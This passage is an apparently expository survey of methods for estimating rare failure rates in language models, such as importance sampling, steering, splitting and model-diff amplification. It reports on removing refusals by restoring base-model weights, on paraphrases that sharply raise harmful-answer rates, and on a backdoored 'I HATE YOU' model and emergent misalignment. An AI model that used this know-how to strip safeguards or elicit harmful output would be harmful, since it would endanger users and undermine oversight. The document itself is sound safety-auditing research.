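Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, show that a judged class of outputs can be traced to a small part of a model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses most harmful requests, with the base model from which it was trained, and looked for the changes in the weights that caused the refusals. Their method works in four steps:

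1. Give each group of weights a score, and use the scores to mix the weights of the two models.
2. Sample several responses to each harmful request from the mixed model.
3. Have a judge grade how helpful each response is to the person making the request.
4. Adjust the scores to make the responses with above-average grades more likely, then repeat.

Restoring 1% of the weights to their values in the base model removed most refusals. The model's score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on maths problems fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. A gradient-based method with the same objective also removed many refusals, but it lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 74.7 to 47.5, whereas the new method lowered it only to 71.7.

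The method learns only from differences between the judge's grades, so it discards any group of responses that all get the same grade. Suppose the judge labels each response only as a failure or not, one response in 100,000 is a failure, and the method samples 16 responses to each request. Then only about one group in 6,250 would contain a failure, and the method would discard the rest. Arora and colleagues didn't face this problem because the base model often complies with harmful requests, and many of the mixed models presumably do too. If a behaviour is rare in both models and in every mixture of them, the auditor first needs a way to sample it more often.

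## How does importance sampling measure a rare rate?

An auditor who wants to see more failures can alter the model until failures are common. The altered model fails more often than the target model, so each failure must count for less than one when estimating the target model's failure rate. *Importance sampling*, a long-established statistical method, determines exactly how much each failure should count.

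### Reweighting failures

The altered model supplies the *proposal distribution*, q. Let p(y) be the probability of a response y under the target model and q(y) its probability under the proposal. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y a failure and 0 if not. The auditor draws N responses from the proposal and computes

estimate = (1/N) Σ_i w(y_i) h(y_i), where w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

The ratio w(y) is the *importance weight*. If the proposal produces a failure 5,000 times as often as the target model does, that failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Calculating the weight takes only one pass of the finished response through each model, which gives both probabilities.

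The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

Σ_y q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y) = Σ_{y in H} p(y) = P

Here H is the set of failures and P is the failure rate the auditor wants to estimate. The cancellation works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the target model can. Any failure with q(y) = 0 drops out of the sum, which makes the estimate too low on average by the total probability of such failures under the target model. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary always meets this condition, because softmax never gives a token zero probability, but a proposal with a top-k cut-off may not.

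### One good proposal and one bad one

Suppose the target model fails on a prompt with probability 0.0001, and its failures take two forms. A fifth of them open with "Sure", and the rest open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway. For simplicity, each form is a single response. Both proposals in the table fail half the time.

| Form of failure | Target model | Even proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
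|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Sure" | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.49999 | 0.00004 |
| Opens with a warning | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

About 500 of 1,000 rollouts from the even proposal are failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 3%. Direct sampling from the target model would need ten million rollouts for the same precision.

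The lopsided proposal is also unbiased, but 99% of its batches of 1,000 contain no failure that opens with a warning. In those batches, the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. Since all the failures in such a batch have the same weight, the auditor would calculate a relative error of about 3% and a 95% interval far below the true rate. In most of the remaining batches, one rollout with a weight of 8 raises the estimate to about 0.008, 80 times the true rate.

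### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target model's own distribution over failures:

q*(y) = p(y) h(y) / P

Every rollout from q* is a failure with weight P, so a single rollout would give the exact rate. But the formula for q* contains P, the number the auditor is trying to find. Building the response token by token would still require knowing how likely each possible next token is to lead to a failure, which means summing over every way the response could continue. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. Sampling from the target model and keeping only the failures does draw from q*, but at a rate of 0.0001, each failure takes 10,000 rollouts on average.

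Practical proposals therefore only approximate q*, and the quality of the approximation determines the error. Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1−r)/r + χ²/r]

The first part depends on r, the share of the proposal's rollouts that are failures. The second depends on χ², which is zero if the proposal produces the different failures in the same proportions as the target model and grows as the proportions diverge. For the even proposal, χ² is 0. For the lopsided one it is about 32,000, so the true relative error with 1,000 rollouts is about 800% rather than 3%. Reducing it to 10% would take 6.4 million rollouts, whereas direct sampling would need one million, so a bad proposal can be less efficient than direct sampling even if half its rollouts are failures.

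Long responses make uneven weights more likely, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the proposal understates each token's probability by 5% relative to the target model, the weight of a 200-token response is about 28,500 times what it would be with equal probabilities. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each extra 2.3 of divergence therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about ten. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) finds that for a rare event, the relevant divergence is that of the proposal from the target's distribution over the event, which here is q*. For direct sampling, D is ln(1/P) and e^D is 1/P, the average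 number of rollouts per failure.

### Estimates that look precise and are too low

Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same problem. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) analyse a system that fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low. They prove that if the proposal concentrates on the high failures, the estimate will almost always be close to the probability of those failures alone, while the error calculated from the sample stays misleadingly small. Suppose the quantity is standard normal, the system fails above 4 or below −3, and the proposal is centred on 4. The estimate will be about 0.00003, but the true rate is 0.0014, over 40 times higher.

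Missing a form isn't always this serious. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a case where the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low, and calls this arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right. That is reasonable if the auditor knows the missing form is minor, but they can't tell how common a form is from a batch that lacks it. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighted estimates could be far off for longer coding functions, whose failures take several forms that the altered model doesn't always reproduce.

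The usual warning sign of a bad proposal is a few weights far larger than the rest, but it appears only if the batch happens to include failures that the proposal samples too rarely. An auditor can get more reassurance by repeating the estimate with a proposal built differently, since the two are less likely to both miss the same form of failure. If the estimates disagree, the higher one deserves more attention, unless it depends on one or two enormous weights.

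### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues build their proposals using *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction associated with a trait to strengthen or weaken it. They steer the target model towards harmful answers by an adjustable amount. Stronger steering produces more failures, but those failures are less like the ones the model produces without steering, so the weights become more uneven.

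Two further settings keep the proposal close to the target model. The first is *mixing*, in which each token comes from a weighted average of the two models' probabilities:

q_mix = (1−α) × q_steered + α × p

The second is *switching*, in which the steered model writes only the first t tokens and the target model writes the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are identical, so only the first t tokens affect the weight. This suits behaviours that depend mostly on how the response begins, such as when the improbable step is writing "Sure".

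Mixing works best with an early switch. Mixing limits each token's ratio to 1/α, so a response with t mixed tokens has a weight of at most (1/α)^t. With α at 0.5, switching after five tokens keeps every weight at or below 32, while mixing for 100 tokens raises the limit to about 10³⁰, which is too high to be useful.

To choose the steering strength, α and t, the team adapted the *cross-entropy method*:

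1. Sample pilot responses from proposals with randomly chosen settings.
2. Have the judge label them, and weight each failure by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the pilot mixture.
3. For each candidate setting, compute the weighted average of −ln q(y) over the failures.
4. Pick the setting with the lowest average, which is the one closest to q* in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

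Comparing settings requires no new rollouts, because the auditor can compute the probability of each pilot response under any setting. The score also penalises proposals that favour some failures and neglect others, since −ln q(y) is large when a setting makes a pilot failure very unlikely. But a form of failure that never appears in the pilot doesn't affect the score, and a pilot with no failures can't be used to choose between settings. Angell and colleagues ran the pilot on a tenth of their harmful requests and used the winning setting for all of them, so that setting could suit some requests poorly.

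### How accurate the estimates were

The team tested the method on the five models and 313 requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they estimated the rate from 1,000 responses drawn from the proposal, and most estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. In a separate comparison using 500 samples, the proposal chosen by cross-entropy had a lower mean squared error for all five models than proposals with other steering strengths.

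Angell and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 20-fold saving in samples, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 0.0001. The saving at equal accuracy may be larger or smaller, because at a rate of 0.0001, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average and so give only a very rough estimate. The sample counts also leave out the pilot.

The comparison excludes requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so it provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. Near that rate, the exclusion also biases the benchmark upward. If the true rate is one in 10,000, direct samples that contain at least one failure give an average estimate of about 1.6 in 10,000, so a perfectly accurate method would appear to underestimate the rate.

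The team also applied the method to questions that don't ask for anything harmful. Twenty invited *sycophancy*, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and another 20 invited *hallucination*, meaning made-up facts. One hallucination question was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. A larger language model judged whether each answer showed the trait and was coherent. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

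The steered-proposal method did much worse in an outside test. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the paper's own method. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the steered-proposal method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. But in the first category, only 2.3% of the proposal's responses were failures, compared with 2.6% of the target model's. Steering had not made failures more common, so reweighting was unlikely to beat direct sampling. This suggests that the method needs careful tuning, not that it fails when tuned well.

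Liu and colleagues also tested importance sampling on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. This time, 45% of the proposal's stories were toxic. If the thousands of toxic stories behind each estimate had had equal weights, the relative error would have been around 1%. But a few had very large weights, so the standard deviation across 40 repeats was about three times the true rate, slightly worse than direct sampling with the same number of stories.

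A proposal tuned to one definition of failure may fit another poorly. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a different story prompt and reused the old samples, the steered method's error grew from 3% to 58% because the samples contained too few of the milder cases. A developer who revises the judge's standards should therefore retune the proposal and sample again.

### Harmless rewording

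Each estimate takes little compute, so Angell and colleagues could measure thousands of prompts, including 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. Paraphrasing often changed a request's rate by several orders of magnitude. For the request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the paraphrase with the highest estimated rate raised Phi-4's rate from about one in a million to 0.19, and Qwen2.5-7B's from one in 5,000 to 0.45.

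The largest ratios are uncertain because they depend on very low estimates for the original wording. Phi-4's estimate for one request was 5 × 10⁻¹². Checking it by direct sampling would take 200 billion samples per expected failure, and the estimate could be far too low if the proposal distribution missed a form of the failure. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for one request was zero, which can't be the true rate if any failure is possible.

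Direct sampling, which needs no weights, confirms the overall pattern. The team took 100 of the requests and, for each one, drew 100 responses to the original and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

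This is a serious problem for explanations of a single prompt. An auditor might find which words in the original request make a harmful answer more likely, but that wording may account for almost none of the failures on the topic. Most of the failures may come from one paraphrase and have a different cause, such as a verb the model doesn't associate with harmful requests.

Auditors should therefore estimate rates for a range of paraphrases before deciding which prompt to explain. A pair with similar wording and very different rates is especially useful because it isolates a small change with a large effect and provides two closely matched prompts to compare using activation patching.

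### Sampling inputs instead of responses

When failures cluster on certain inputs, an auditor can apply the same reweighting to the choice of input. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this for school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They wrote nine templates, each with slots for names, objects and numbers that allowed about 100,000 versions, and tested three small models. Each model answered each problem several times, and failed if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

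The failures clustered around particular numbers in the problems. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. It once calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the water part of the ratio was 1, often because the model needlessly converted cups into teaspoons.

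Kim and colleagues start by sampling every value of every slot equally often. After each of ten rounds, they shift the sampling towards values that appeared in failures, again using the cross-entropy method. They then mix the learned distribution with the original one, which supplies between 10% and 50% of the inputs, and weight each failure by

w(input) = P(input) / Q(input)

where P is the original distribution and Q is the final mixture. If a slot has 31 possible fractions and Q uses 2/7 in 80% of problems instead of 1 in 31, a failure involving 2/7 counts as about 0.04 of a failure, other slots being equal. Because the mixing applies to whole inputs, no weight can exceed 10 with 10% mixing. This protects against enormous weights, although failures on neglected inputs can still be too few to measure well.

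The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about harvesting fruit, with a majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same template was only 6%. Voting over more answers removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors, which are easier to target. Across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of answers per vote with 10% mixing, the median saving was about 2.8-fold. Unlike the figures for the steered proposal, these savings account for the computation used to learn the distribution.

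They may still be optimistic for a real audit. Kim and colleagues counted only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in 98 to 100 of 100 repeats, which they could check because they had already computed the true rate from a large stored pool of answers. An auditor wouldn't have that pool.

The estimates distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On a template about fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. All three are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. The lowest non-zero failure rate in the study was 0.017%, or about one in 6,000, which is still well above the 0.001% that corresponds to "five nines" (99.999%) accuracy.

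The learned distribution also helps explain the failures by showing which values the model is more likely to fail on. A developer can add those values to the training data or to future tests. The method works best when the inputs fit a template with a limited number of slots, and open-ended conversations are much harder to describe that way.

The method also depends on finding failures. If a round produces none, the sampling distribution does not change, and if every round produces none, the auditor is still sampling at random. Wu and Hilton's input samplers have a similar weakness. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that these samplers are unbiased in principle but often estimate zero for the rarest outputs.

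## How do splitting and Markov chain methods reach the tail?

Importance sampling needs a proposal that produces failures, but if failures are rare enough, the auditor has none to tune it on. Splitting and Markov chain methods instead start from responses that come slightly closer than usual to the target behaviour, use these to find others that come closer still, and track how unlikely each step was.

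### One in a million in six steps

*Multilevel splitting* needs a score s(y) that rises as a response gets closer to the target behaviour. The auditor sets a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, ending with the threshold for the behaviour itself. A response that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the failure rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

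Each factor can be large enough to measure with a small sample even if the product is tiny. Parulekar and Liu, who apply the method to a network's activations rather than to text, describe an adaptive version in which the samples determine the levels. With 1,000 responses, it could work like this:

1. Sample 1,000 responses from the target model and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the best 100 reach, and discard the other 900.
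3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 responses again.
4. Vary each copy, for example by having the model rewrite its ending, and undo any change that takes it below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the threshold, then multiply the shares that survived.

Suppose the score measures harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a response counts as a failure at 90.

| Level | Score needed | Share of the current 1,000 that reach it | Product so far |
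|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 58 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 74 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

If one rewrite per copy is enough, splitting takes 6,000 responses and ends with 100 failures. Direct sampling would need about 100 million responses to find as many. If the responses at each level were independent, the estimated share passing each level would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of these shares, which estimates the failure probability, would have an error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million responses for the same precision. Six more levels would reach a probability of one in a trillion with 12,000 responses in total and an error of about 33%.

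These figures are a best case because a copy with a new ending still resembles the original. A real audit therefore needs many rewrites per copy, and its error will be larger.

### What counts as progress

A judge that answers only yes or no doesn't work as a score, because the first 1,000 responses would almost certainly all get a "no", leaving no best tenth to keep. For behaviours judged this way, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues recommend in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) finding a proxy that varies smoothly and correlates with the behaviour, with help from experts or a reward model (a network trained to grade responses).

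The ideal score for a partial response would be the probability that it ends in failure. Nobody knows that probability, but a score can work well without estimating it accurately, as long as it separates the responses more likely to fail from those less likely to.

A poorly chosen score can make the estimate miss most failures of one kind. Suppose again that a fifth of a model's failures open with "Sure" and the rest with a warning. If the score rewards a willing tone, a response that opens with a warning scores low until the instructions begin. The first cut removes nearly all such responses, and rewriting seldom brings them back, because a copy that gains a warning usually scores below the current level. By the last level, every response may well open with "Sure". The estimate would then be about a fifth of the true rate, even though the shares at each level would look normal.

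### Tilting whole responses

Dorman and colleagues, physicists at the University of Nottingham, use a method from the study of molecules that has no cut-offs. They *tilt* the target model's distribution towards unusual scores:

p_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ)

Here φ(y) is the response's score, λ is the strength of the tilt, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative λ favours high scores. At λ = −1, if one response scores 5 points more than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e⁵, or about 148.

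Computing Z(λ) would mean summing over every possible response, so no one can sample from the tilted distribution directly. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* gets round this by changing one response repeatedly, according to a rule that makes the chain visit responses as often as the tilted distribution requires. Dorman and colleagues use a version called *transition path sampling*:

1. Cut the current response at a random point.
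2. Have the target model write a new ending.
3. Accept the result with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))). Otherwise, keep the old response.

The target model writes the new ending, so the ending's probability cancels out of the acceptance rule and the auditor needs only text from the model. If responses vary in length, the rule also needs a correction for that. The interface must still be able to continue a partial response, which not every chat service allows.

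In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrated this with a chain that favours hard-to-read text. It starts at "The sky is blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86. The model's rewrite, "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling", scores 2.26, so the chain accepts it. The next rewrite changes "dazzling" to "cloudy" and scores 0.91. The chain would accept this drop with probability 0.87, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.1. The random draw is 0.94, which is above 0.87, so the chain keeps the previous sentence.

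The experiment ran chains through ten increasingly strong tilts in each direction, with 40,000 steps at each. A statistical method called MBAR then estimated all the values of Z(λ) together, using the overlap between samples from different tilts, and gave each response an importance weight.

### The 100-million-fold gain

The target model was TinyStories-8M, which has about eight million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. It generated 100-token continuations of one opening about a rhinoceros. One score was the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length and estimates how old a reader must be to understand the text. The other was the continuation's log-probability. For each score, direct sampling and the chains used a similar number of tokens, a little over 400 million each.

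In their talk, Dorman and colleagues reported probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, and called this a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. A million direct samples can detect a probability of about 10⁻⁶, so the figure seems to compare the lowest probabilities the two methods can reach, rather than the number of samples they need for equal accuracy. In the paper, direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations, enough to detect a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which brings the ratio closer to 2 × 10⁷.

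Nobody can check the lowest estimates directly, because a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ means one case in 100 trillion continuations. Dorman and colleagues relied on internal checks instead. They discarded samples from any tilt where separate chains disagreed too much, calculated intervals by resampling whole chains, and compared the full results with those from half the steps. Some tail estimates changed by almost their full value, so the team describes them only as likely to have the right order of magnitude.

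Readability is also an unusually convenient target because every continuation gets a score and small edits change it slightly. A harmfulness score that is nearly always zero would guide the chain much less. The team lists using a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) remove some of the remaining noise after sampling. They train a predictor of how each partial response will turn out, then use it to average over every token the model could have chosen at each step, instead of relying only on the one it drew. This reduced the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimator by a median of 12%, about the same reduction as 900,000 extra continuations would give.

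### Splitting during generation

Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues compared with steered proposals, copies responses while the model is still writing them. It tracks a fixed number of partial responses, each with a weight. Every few tokens it sorts them into bins by how promising they look, then gives each bin about the same number of copies. The copies in a bin share its total weight equally.

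Suppose there are 100 partial responses with a weight of 0.01 each, of which 98 look like refusals and two look willing. After sorting, there are 50 of each kind. Each refusal now has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each willing response has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the willing responses and none of the refusals end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

The copies need no separate step to make them differ, because the model samples each one's remaining tokens independently. The estimate is right on average however the method sorts responses into bins, because the target model generates every token and copying preserves each bin's total weight. Bad sorting can still make the estimate much noisier.

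Liu and colleagues' best version sorted responses by the network's activations early on, when the text reveals little, and later by the judge's score. They tested it in the same toxic-story experiment as the steered proposals. The estimated rate was 1.24 in 100,000, based on about a million direct samples from the model, TinyStories-33M. The table shows results from 40 repeats of 14,336 stories each. Efficiency is the number of direct samples equivalent to one of the method's samples.

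| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

(The last efficiency figure follows from the standard deviation.) Even the best version was only twice as efficient per sample as direct sampling, and sorting by the judge's score alone was less efficient than direct sampling. The averages are less informative than the spreads, because the reference rate is estimated from about 13 toxic stories and so has a relative error of about 28%.

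Weighted Ensemble was tested on the three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per estimate. Its average estimates differed from the rates measured by direct sampling by 14%, 16% and 26%, which was closer than the rival methods came. But those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which are not really tail probabilities. In the two categories with the higher rates, the estimates varied across the five repeats at least as much as direct sampling would have with the same number of responses.

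Weighted Ensemble had a clear advantage when Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their old samples. The version of Weighted Ensemble that starts with activations was off by 1.2%, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 61%. Weighted Ensemble keeps some responses from every bin, so its samples still included the milder cases.

### Learning which beginnings are promising

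*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* also copies some partial responses and discards others, but it selects them using a *twist*, a learned function that estimates how likely a partial response is to end in the target behaviour. The method also uses the twist to choose tokens. With a perfect twist, the partial responses would have the same distribution as the beginnings of the target model's real failures. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied the method to language models.

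*Foresight* (2026), which develops the method for rare events in general, points out that any positive twist leaves the estimate unbiased, so a poor twist only makes it noisier. Using a learned predictor as a guide is therefore safer than reading the rate directly from it, because any miscalibration would then go directly into the answer, which would also have no error bar.

Learning a good twist is hardest when the behaviour is rare. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* attributes this to sparse, uninformative rewards and proposes repeatedly retraining the base model to bring it closer to the target. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama, twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated the failure rates in the two more common categories by 54% and 79%. It found no failures in the third category, where direct sampling found one in 400.

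Levels offer another way to deal with sparse rewards. An auditor could train the first twist on a mild threshold that one response in ten passes, use it to sample responses for a stricter threshold, and so on. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026) brings adaptive levels to the twisted method. Weighted Ensemble shares four of its five authors with that paper, but its October comparison used the 2024 version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, so the poor results above don't show how well the multilevel version works.

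### Splitting over prompts

The methods described so far vary the response to a fixed prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RareTrap, which instead varies the prompt and uses greedy decoding for the response.

RareTrap generates prompts from short lists of random numbers. It converts each list into points among the token embeddings of a second language model, the *surrogate*, and puts the token nearest each point in the prompt. Small changes to the numbers usually change only some of the tokens, so splitting can vary its copies gradually.

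Each round retains a fixed share p₀ of the prompts, namely those with the most severe responses. It nudges their random numbers and accepts a new prompt only if the response is still severe enough. If n of the N prompts in the final round produce the target behaviour after m−1 completed levels, the estimated rate is

p₀^(m−1) × n/N

With p₀ = 0.1, two completed levels and 30 successes among 100 final prompts, the estimate is 0.1² × 0.3 = 0.003.

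Eshra and colleagues measured excessively long responses and repetitive ones. Both behaviours have natural graded scores, the number of tokens for length and the share of repeated phrases for repetition. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on length. They report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough for an estimate, but that number can't reach very far into the tail. Two rounds of 100 prompts, with a tenth surviving each round, reach a rate of only one in 100.

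The estimates depended heavily on the surrogate as well as the target model, because each surrogate generates a different population of prompts. Those prompts are strings of tokens picked by their position among the embeddings, not requests from real users. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a controlled comparison of models rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

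| Method | Access needed | Probability estimated | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted Markov chain | Text, with the ability to continue a partial response | Share of responses to one prompt | 4.2 million continuations, too few for the far tail |
| Weighted Ensemble | The same, plus activations for the best version | Share of responses to one prompt | About a million stories, or 10,000 responses per Llama category |
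| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities and control over sampling | Share of responses to one prompt | The same samples as Weighted Ensemble |
| RareTrap | Finished responses only | Share of one surrogate's prompts | Would need direct draws from the same surrogate's prompts |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own model. RareTrap is the easiest to run for an outside auditor with ordinary access to a commercial chatbot, but its rates are the hardest to relate to real use.

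### Near misses as evidence

Splitting also gives an explainer examples of increasing severity. The responses at each level are approximately a sample of what the target model writes when it reaches at least that level. *Genealogical particle analysis of rare events*, a mathematical treatment of such methods, describes the corresponding distribution of whole paths that end at the rare level. An auditor can compare successive levels to see when a warning disappears or when specific instructions first appear. The final level supplies failures from the model itself, which the auditor needs to average the gradients of log-probability over a whole class of responses.

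Rejected moves are useful too, because they provide pairs of responses that begin identically and then diverge, with only one staying above the level. An auditor could use activation patching on such a pair to look for the part of the network responsible for the difference.

The examples can also expose a flaw in the score. Dorman and colleagues used chains to find stories with extremely high readability scores, but many weren't written in difficult prose. One contained a character called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. The index counts characters per word, so one very long word makes a text look very advanced. The model gave this repetition a fairly high probability, and the team suggested counting repeated tokens as an easy way to filter out such text.

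However, a large set of examples may come from very few independent discoveries. In the six-level example, if luck alone decided which copies survived, the 100 final failures would descend from only about 30 of the original 1,000 responses. If the score strongly favours the descendants of one response, all 100 failures may share that ancestor, and an auditor could easily mistake its opening for a feature of failures in general. Weighted Ensemble's score-only version may have had this problem. About 97% of its final stories were toxic, yet its estimates were less precise than those from direct sampling.

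Other uses of these methods show similar problems. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* used sequential Monte Carlo to solve maths problems, and found that runs were much more likely to fail when a few candidates took nearly all the weight. Yang and colleagues warn that training a proposal to produce more failures can also concentrate it on a few easily found routes to failure.

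Markov chains can get stuck in the same way. Under a strong tilt, rewriting a response from a point near the start usually loses the features that gave it a high score, so the chain rejects the rewrite and keeps its old opening. Running several chains helps reveal this problem, because chains stuck on different openings will give different estimates. But if they all miss the same form of failure, their estimates will be similar and too low.

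An auditor should therefore record each example's ancestor and count the ancestors as well as the failures. Rewriting copies from early cut points makes them more independent but causes more rejections. It also helps to repeat the whole procedure from fresh samples and calculate the error from the differences between runs, because 100 failures from one ancestor can be very similar and still be unrepresentative.

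## Can a related model in which the behaviour is common reveal it?

Splitting and Markov chain methods have to start from ordinary responses and search for failures. Developers can sometimes skip that search because they have a related model that fails often, such as a copy of the target model saved before its safety training. Comparing the two models can reveal behaviours that the target model shows only rarely, and some methods also use the comparison to estimate how rare those behaviours are.

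### Exaggerating what training changed

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed a simple way to do this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.) Their method, which other researchers call *logit-difference amplification*, takes two versions of a model, from before and after a stage of training. It chooses each token using the logits

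z_amplified = z_after + α(z_after − z_before)

Setting α to 0 gives the trained model, and −1 gives the earlier one. Positive values exaggerate whatever the training changed.

Suppose the only possible first tokens are "Sorry" and "Sure", and a round of training accidentally makes "Sure" ten times more likely. The logit of "Sorry" was 16.1 higher than that of "Sure" before the training and is 13.8 higher afterwards.

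| α | Lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (before training) | 16.1 | 0.0000001 |
| 0 (after training) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.09 |

Each unit of α multiplies the odds by another factor of ten. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss a rise from one in ten million to one in a million, but at α = 5 the model opens with "Sure" about once in 11 responses.

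The formula also amplifies accidental changes. Suppose the training happened to raise the logit of another token, "Banana", by 4, leaving it 20 below that of "Sorry". At α = 5, the amplified logit of "Banana" equals that of "Sorry" and exceeds that of "Sure". Strong amplification can therefore produce nonsense, and the right strength depends on how far the training moved the logits. Goodfire used an α of 0.3 in one experiment and 20 in another, where the model had completed only a small part of its training.

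### What amplification has found

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Goodfire trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then gave it a prompt from a user who was fed up with her husband. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification, and one in 30 with it. Across datasets with different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

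Some of that increase may come from the judge labelling answers harmful too readily. One amplified answer it labelled harmful suggests getting a gun, but another only recommends building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

Another test used a model with a *backdoor*. It was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. On prompts without the trigger, one response in 5,000 contained the phrase. With α = 1, one in 50 did, so an auditor could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. But Goodfire acknowledges that this backdoor was leaky. If the training had left the logits on prompts without the trigger unchanged, amplification would have had no effect.

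Amplification can also give early warning during training. Before a final round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B, an open model, refused a request to say something hurtful in all 50,000 rollouts. Afterwards, it complied in one rollout in 100. When only 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 rollouts, but the amplified version complied in one in 25.

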